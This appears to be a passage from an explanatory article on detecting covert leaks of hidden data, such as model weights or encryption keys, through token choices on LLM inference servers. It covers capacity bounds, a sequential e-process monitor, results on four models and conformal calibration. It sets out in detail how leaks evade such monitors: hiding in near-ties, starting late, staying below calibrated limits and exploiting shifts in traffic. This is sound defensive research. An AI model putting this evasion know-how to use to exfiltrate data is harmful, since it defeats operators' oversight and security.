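| 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The printed formula allows one bit of hidden information per token when the server never has a choice, even though the server can't hide anything in that case. It allows none when the server has a choice at half of all positions, which is too strict under the proof's assumptions. With the correction, Theorem 5.2 is always at least as strict as Theorem 5.3, as Rinberg and colleagues intended.

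Even the corrected number is too optimistic for real text, because it assumes that $p$ is the same at every position, while near-ties are concentrated in some places. If a known fifth of the positions had $p = 0.1$ and the rest had $p = 0$, the average would still be 0.02, but the capacity would be about 0.0014 bits per token, five times as high.

Theorem 5.3 doesn't have this error, but its allowance can be larger than it looks. The proof considers an intruder who explores $N$ possible continuations in search of a response of $k$ tokens in which at least a share $p'$ of the positions offer a choice. The chance of finding one is at most

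$$N e^{-k D(p' \| p)},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $p'$ is from $p$. For a response of 500 tokens, 500 continuations and $p = 0.02$, this bound is greater than 1 at $p' = 0.04$, so it doesn't rule out a response with twice the usual number of near-ties. At $p' = 0.06$ it falls below one in 1,000. For two-way near-ties and responses of this length, the theorem therefore supports a limit of about 0.06 bits per token, three times what $p$ alone suggests. Longer responses bring the limit closer to 0.02.

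All three theorems concern single responses. The earlier version of the paper also sketches a limit on an intruder's chance of success when a service sends $M$ responses and checks $B$ of them. The limit includes the term $(M-B)/M$, the share of responses that nobody checks. With 108,000 checks among 500 million responses, this term alone is 0.9998, so the limit allows an intruder to succeed almost every time. Rinberg and colleagues include the term because an intruder can put as much as possible into a few responses and hope that nobody checks them. This concern is reasonable for an encryption key, but a terabyte of weights would not fit into a few responses.

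## Adding up evidence over many responses

An operator who has a limit on hidden information still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. An alarm at the first dangerous token would soon go off on honest traffic. A stricter rule would delay the first false alarm, but any rule that tests each response separately with a fixed false-alarm rate will eventually flag an honest server. If each honest response has a one in 10,000 chance of setting off the alarm, a service that sends a million responses a day will have about 100 false alarms daily.

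A slow leak is hard to detect in a single response because it may add only one or two mismatches, which an honest server could also have produced. The leak becomes visible only as a small excess of mismatches over many responses.

Rinberg and colleagues describe scoring each token, pooling the scores over some larger unit, and flagging units whose pooled score is too high. They leave the pooling method to the operator because the right choice depends on how an intruder spreads the message. An average suits a leak that is spread evenly, while the 90th percentile suits one that strongly affects at least a tenth of the tokens.

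Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed a pooling method in October 2026. Their monitor updates a running total of evidence after each response and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if monitoring never ends.

### Events in whole responses

The verifier replays each response and records the gap between the two largest sums of logit and noise at every mismatch. Honest mismatches are mostly near-ties, so a mismatch at a wide gap is more suspicious. The monitor uses seven thresholds, $b_0$ to $b_6$, and defines one event for each:

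$$A_{j,m} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if response } j \text{ has a mismatch with a gap of at least } b_m,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The lowest threshold is zero, so any mismatch triggers that event. The other six come from the gaps in 125 honest responses. For Llama-3.2-3B they are about 0.04, 0.12, 0.24, 0.47, 1.05 and 2.29. A response with two mismatches, at gaps of 0.01 and 0.30, would trigger only the events for the four lowest thresholds.

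Each response gives only a yes or no for each threshold, so a response with 20 mismatches may count no more than a response with one.

The verifier then uses another 125 honest responses to set the upper limit $q$ on each event's honest rate, as described earlier. If $k$ of $n$ responses triggered the event, the general formula for $q$ is

$$\sum_{r=0}^{k}\binom{n}{r}q^r(1-q)^{n-r} = \eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is again 0.005/7. The allowance is 5.6 percentage points for an event that never occurs, and it is larger for common events. If 94 of the 125 responses (75 per cent) triggered an event, the limit would be about 86 per cent.

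### Updating the evidence

The evidence for each threshold starts at 1. After each response, the monitor multiplies it by

$$E = 1 + \lambda\,(A - q),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The update works like a bet that the event will occur, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The monitor has to choose $\lambda$ before it sees the response, and the largest value it may choose is $0.5/q$.

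Suppose an honest server triggers an event in 5 per cent of responses and $q$ is also 0.05. The largest bet is then $\lambda = 10$. An event multiplies the evidence by $1 + 10 \times 0.95 = 10.5$, and its absence multiplies it by $1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. The average on honest traffic is

$$0.05 \times 10.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 1,$$

so the bet is fair and the evidence has no tendency to grow. If the true rate is below $q$, the average is below 1 and the bet loses on average.

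The largest bet isn't always the best one. Suppose a leak raises the rate from 5 to 20 per cent. In five typical responses, one event and four non-events would multiply the evidence by $10.5 \times 0.5^4$, or 0.66, so it would shrink even though the server is leaking. The bet that makes the evidence grow fastest in the long run is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{r-q}{q(1-q)},$$

where $r$ is the actual rate of events. For $r = 0.2$ this gives a bet of about 3.2. An event then multiplies the evidence by 4 and a non-event by 0.84, and five typical responses double it.

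Because $r$ is unknown, the monitor estimates it from earlier responses, after adding half an event and half a non-event to the count. The estimate therefore starts at one half, and the first bet is large. If the server is honest and no event occurs, the estimate falls and the bets get smaller. With $q = 0.05$, nine responses without an event reduce the evidence to about 0.29. By then the estimate has fallen to 5 per cent, and the monitor stops betting until events become more frequent. It makes the largest bet only when it estimates that more than half of all responses trigger the event.

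Finally, the monitor averages the evidence from the seven thresholds and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. This avoids guessing in advance whether a leak will cause many mismatches at small gaps or a few at wide ones. If the evidence at one threshold reaches 1,400, the average is at least 200 even if the other six contribute nothing. In the example, with the best bet from the start, an alarm from one threshold alone would take about 52 responses, compared with 38 if the verifier had known which threshold to watch.

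### Why the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 per cent

Suppose an observer watches an honest server and stops as soon as the evidence reaches 200. No betting strategy can turn fair or losing bets into a winning game, so the expected evidence when the observer stops is at most 1. If the probability of ever reaching 200 is $P$, those cases alone contribute at least $200P$ to the expected value. Therefore

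$$200P \le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P \le 0.5\%.$$

This result is called Ville's inequality, after the mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. It covers every time the evidence might cross the line, so the operator can check the evidence after every response and monitor for as long as they like. Statisticians call a process with this property an e-process.

The argument requires that an honest server triggers each event no more often than $q$. The calibration can fail if the 125 responses happened to contain unusually few events. The probability that this happens for at least one of the seven thresholds is at most 0.5 per cent. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add the two risks to get their overall limit of 1 per cent.

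For the same reason, a leaking server escapes detection if its event rates stay below the limits. If the calibrated limit is 86 per cent, the monitor would never detect a leak that raises the rate of an event from 75 to 80 per cent, however long it runs. With 10,000 calibration responses instead of 125, the limit would be about 77 per cent, and the monitor could eventually detect the excess.

### Results on four models

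Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 250 chat prompts and tested it on another 250. For each test prompt, they generated one honest response and one response for each type of leak. They then drew 1,000 streams from each resulting set of 250 responses, choosing 250 responses at random with replacement for each stream.

When the serving machine lacked the seeded noise, it couldn't tell where the near-ties were, and many of its mismatches occurred at wide gaps. The monitor flagged every stream:

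| Model | Hidden bits per token | Responses before alarm, median (10th to 90th percentile) | Hidden bits sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 (5–7) | about 130 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 (9–13) | about 500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 (9–9) | about 740 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 (10–21) | about 470 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes leaking responses are as long as honest ones. Even detection this fast would come too late to protect a 256-bit encryption key on three of the four models, but it would stop a theft of the weights almost immediately. The researchers tested only one rate per model for this type of leak, and those rates are theoretical estimates, not measurements of a decoded message.

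When the serving machine had the noise, it could confine its mismatches to near-ties, and the results depended on the model and the rate. The table shows the share of streams that the monitor flagged at each rate, in bits per token:

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 | 45.9% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 1.7% at 0.046 |
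| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

On Qwen3-32B, the median alarm came after 85 responses at the middle rate and after 30 at the highest.

For comparison, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the 0.5 per cent limit from Rinberg and colleagues to the vocabulary of Qwen3-30B-A3B and concludes that a seeded replay allows about 0.1 hidden bits per token. The monitor reliably detected leaks at about a quarter to a third of that rate on the two dense models, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it missed a leak at 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a 256-bit key would fit into about 30 responses, while copying the one-terabyte model in the earlier example would take more than 500 days.

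The two mixture-of-experts models were harder to monitor because their honest responses had more mismatches at wide gaps, which raised the calibrated limits. Response length probably also matters, because the monitor counts responses rather than tokens. Qwen3-32B's responses were 60 per cent longer than Qwen3-30B-A3B's, so at the same rate each one contained more deliberate mismatches and was more likely to trigger an event.

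No honest stream set off the alarm. With the responses in their original order, the highest evidence on honest traffic was only about 1.16. This supports the 1 per cent limit only weakly, because all 1,000 honest streams for a model reuse the same 250 responses. The limit depends mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

A stream of 250 responses is also tiny compared with a commercial service's traffic. Over thousands of responses, the monitor might have detected some of the leaks it missed, if they raised an event rate above its limit. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues hope to detect slower leaks by replacing the yes-or-no events with the fixed-seed likelihood score, which also reflects how bad each mismatch is.

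### Leaks that start late, and many servers

Every leaking stream leaked from the first response. An intruder who breaks in later would probably be harder to detect, because the monitor bases its bets on the rate over all earlier responses. Suppose an event has a limit of 5 per cent and occurred in 2 per cent of the first 1,000 responses. If a leak then raises the rate to 20 per cent, the overall average stays below 5 per cent for another 200 responses, during which the monitor doesn't bet on that event.

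An operator could start several copies of the monitor at different times and average their evidence with fixed weights that add up to 1. The false-alarm limit would still hold, for the same reason it holds for the average over seven thresholds, but each copy would need more evidence to set off the alarm alone. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work on restarted monitors of this kind but don't test one.

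The limit also applies to one monitor only. A company that ran a separate monitor on each of 10,000 honest servers could expect up to 50 false alarms in the long run, even if the calibration was sound. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 0.5 per cent across all of them, it would have to raise the alarm line from 200 to two million. Evidence against a leaking server grows exponentially, so reaching two million takes only about 2.7 times as long as reaching 200. A single monitor for all the servers could keep the line at 200, but honest responses from the other servers would mask a leak on one.

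### The three-class classifier as an alarm

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues compared their monitor with the classifier that labels tokens safe, suspicious or dangerous. They used a rank cutoff of 8 and a log-likelihood threshold of −5, and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. Given the error size they assumed, a token falls below the log-likelihood threshold when its sum is about 3.5 lower than the prescribed token's.

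When the serving machine lacked the noise, this alarm flagged none of the leaking streams and all of the honest ones. The leak used only tokens with high logits. Many of them fell below the likelihood threshold, but they ranked high, so the classifier labelled them suspicious, not dangerous. On an honest server, the noise sometimes lifts a low-ranked token into first place. If the replay picks a different token at that position, the served token can fail both the likelihood and rank tests.

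When the noise was on the serving machine, the alarm flagged 100 per cent of both leaking and honest streams on three of the models. On Llama-3.2-3B it flagged 98.4 per cent of honest streams, but only 63.1 per cent of streams with the slowest leak. A difference of a few responses would explain this. If one response in a pool of 250 contains a dangerous token, 63 per cent of random streams will include it, and if four do, 98 per cent will include at least one of them. Four dangerous tokens in the 52,367 honest tokens of the Llama test would be about one in 13,000, close to the false-positive rate of one in 10,000 in the 2025 experiment. The classifier therefore seems to have worked about as well on honest text as its designers reported, and the alarm failed because a single token was enough to trigger it.

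Rinberg and colleagues never proposed that alarm, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that they had to supply the rule themselves. Rinberg and colleagues recommended treating detections as reasons to investigate. They claimed a limit on hidden information, and the comparison doesn't refute that claim. Counting the suspicious tokens that they suggested logging might have exposed the leak that the alarm missed.

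### When the calibration no longer fits the traffic

If later traffic differs from the calibration traffic, false alarms can become almost certain. Suppose the calibrated limit on an event's rate is 5 per cent, and a new type of customer raises the rate for an honest server to 8 per cent. The monitor's bets then win on average, and the honest server would probably set off the alarm after roughly a thousand responses.

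Changes of this size are plausible. In the experiment by Gond and colleagues described earlier, recomputed tokens disagreed about 35 times as often on requests about scientific papers as on chatbot conversations. A customer could also raise the disagreement rate on purpose by sending prompts that produce many near-ties. The guarantee applies to the average rate over the usual mix of prompts. Individual prompts can have different rates, but the guarantee fails if someone changes the mix.

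The experiment didn't test such a change, because the calibration and test prompts were alternate entries from the same collection of conversations. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for different types of traffic. An operator could also recalibrate after a change, but may find it hard to establish that a server is still honest after months of running.

### The conformal method

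The same three researchers have written a companion paper on calibration, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, which is due to appear at an IEEE workshop on information forensics and security in Sendai, Japan, from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the paper studies the same threat on the same data. It equalizes the false-alarm rate per token across positions with different entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token) and adds a test for individual responses.

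Conformal methods judge a new score by its place among honest scores, without assuming a bell curve or any other shape for the errors. *The Randomized BH Procedure* (2026) gives the general formula. If the verifier has $n$ honest scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and higher scores are more suspicious, the p-value of a new score $s$ is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

For example, if four of 999 honest scores are at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A verifier that flags p-values of 0.01 or less will flag an honest token at most 1 per cent of the time. This bound requires the new score and the honest ones to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely.

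A single threshold for all tokens could meet the 1 per cent limit on average and still work badly at some positions. The verifier would flag almost nothing where the model is nearly certain of the next token, because honest mismatches are rare there, and might flag far more than 1 per cent where several tokens are plausible and near-ties are common. Calibrating each group of positions separately solves this. *GridAnchor* (2026) does the same when checking AI-generated statements about power grids, giving each of six classes of statement its own calibration scores and false-alarm limit.

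However, each smaller group needs enough data. *Watermarking* (2026), which applies the method to detecting machine-made content, points out that the smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration examples is $1/(n+1)$, so a threshold of 1 per cent needs at least 99 examples in every group. A threshold of one in 10,000 would need 9,999. The verifier must also fix the groups before it sees the score, because choosing a convenient group afterwards destroys the guarantee.

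The companion paper's test for individual responses controls the false-alarm rate for a single check. This suits an operator who wants to check one particular answer, for instance after a complaint. If the operator applied the test at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate to 250 independent honest responses, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 92 per cent.
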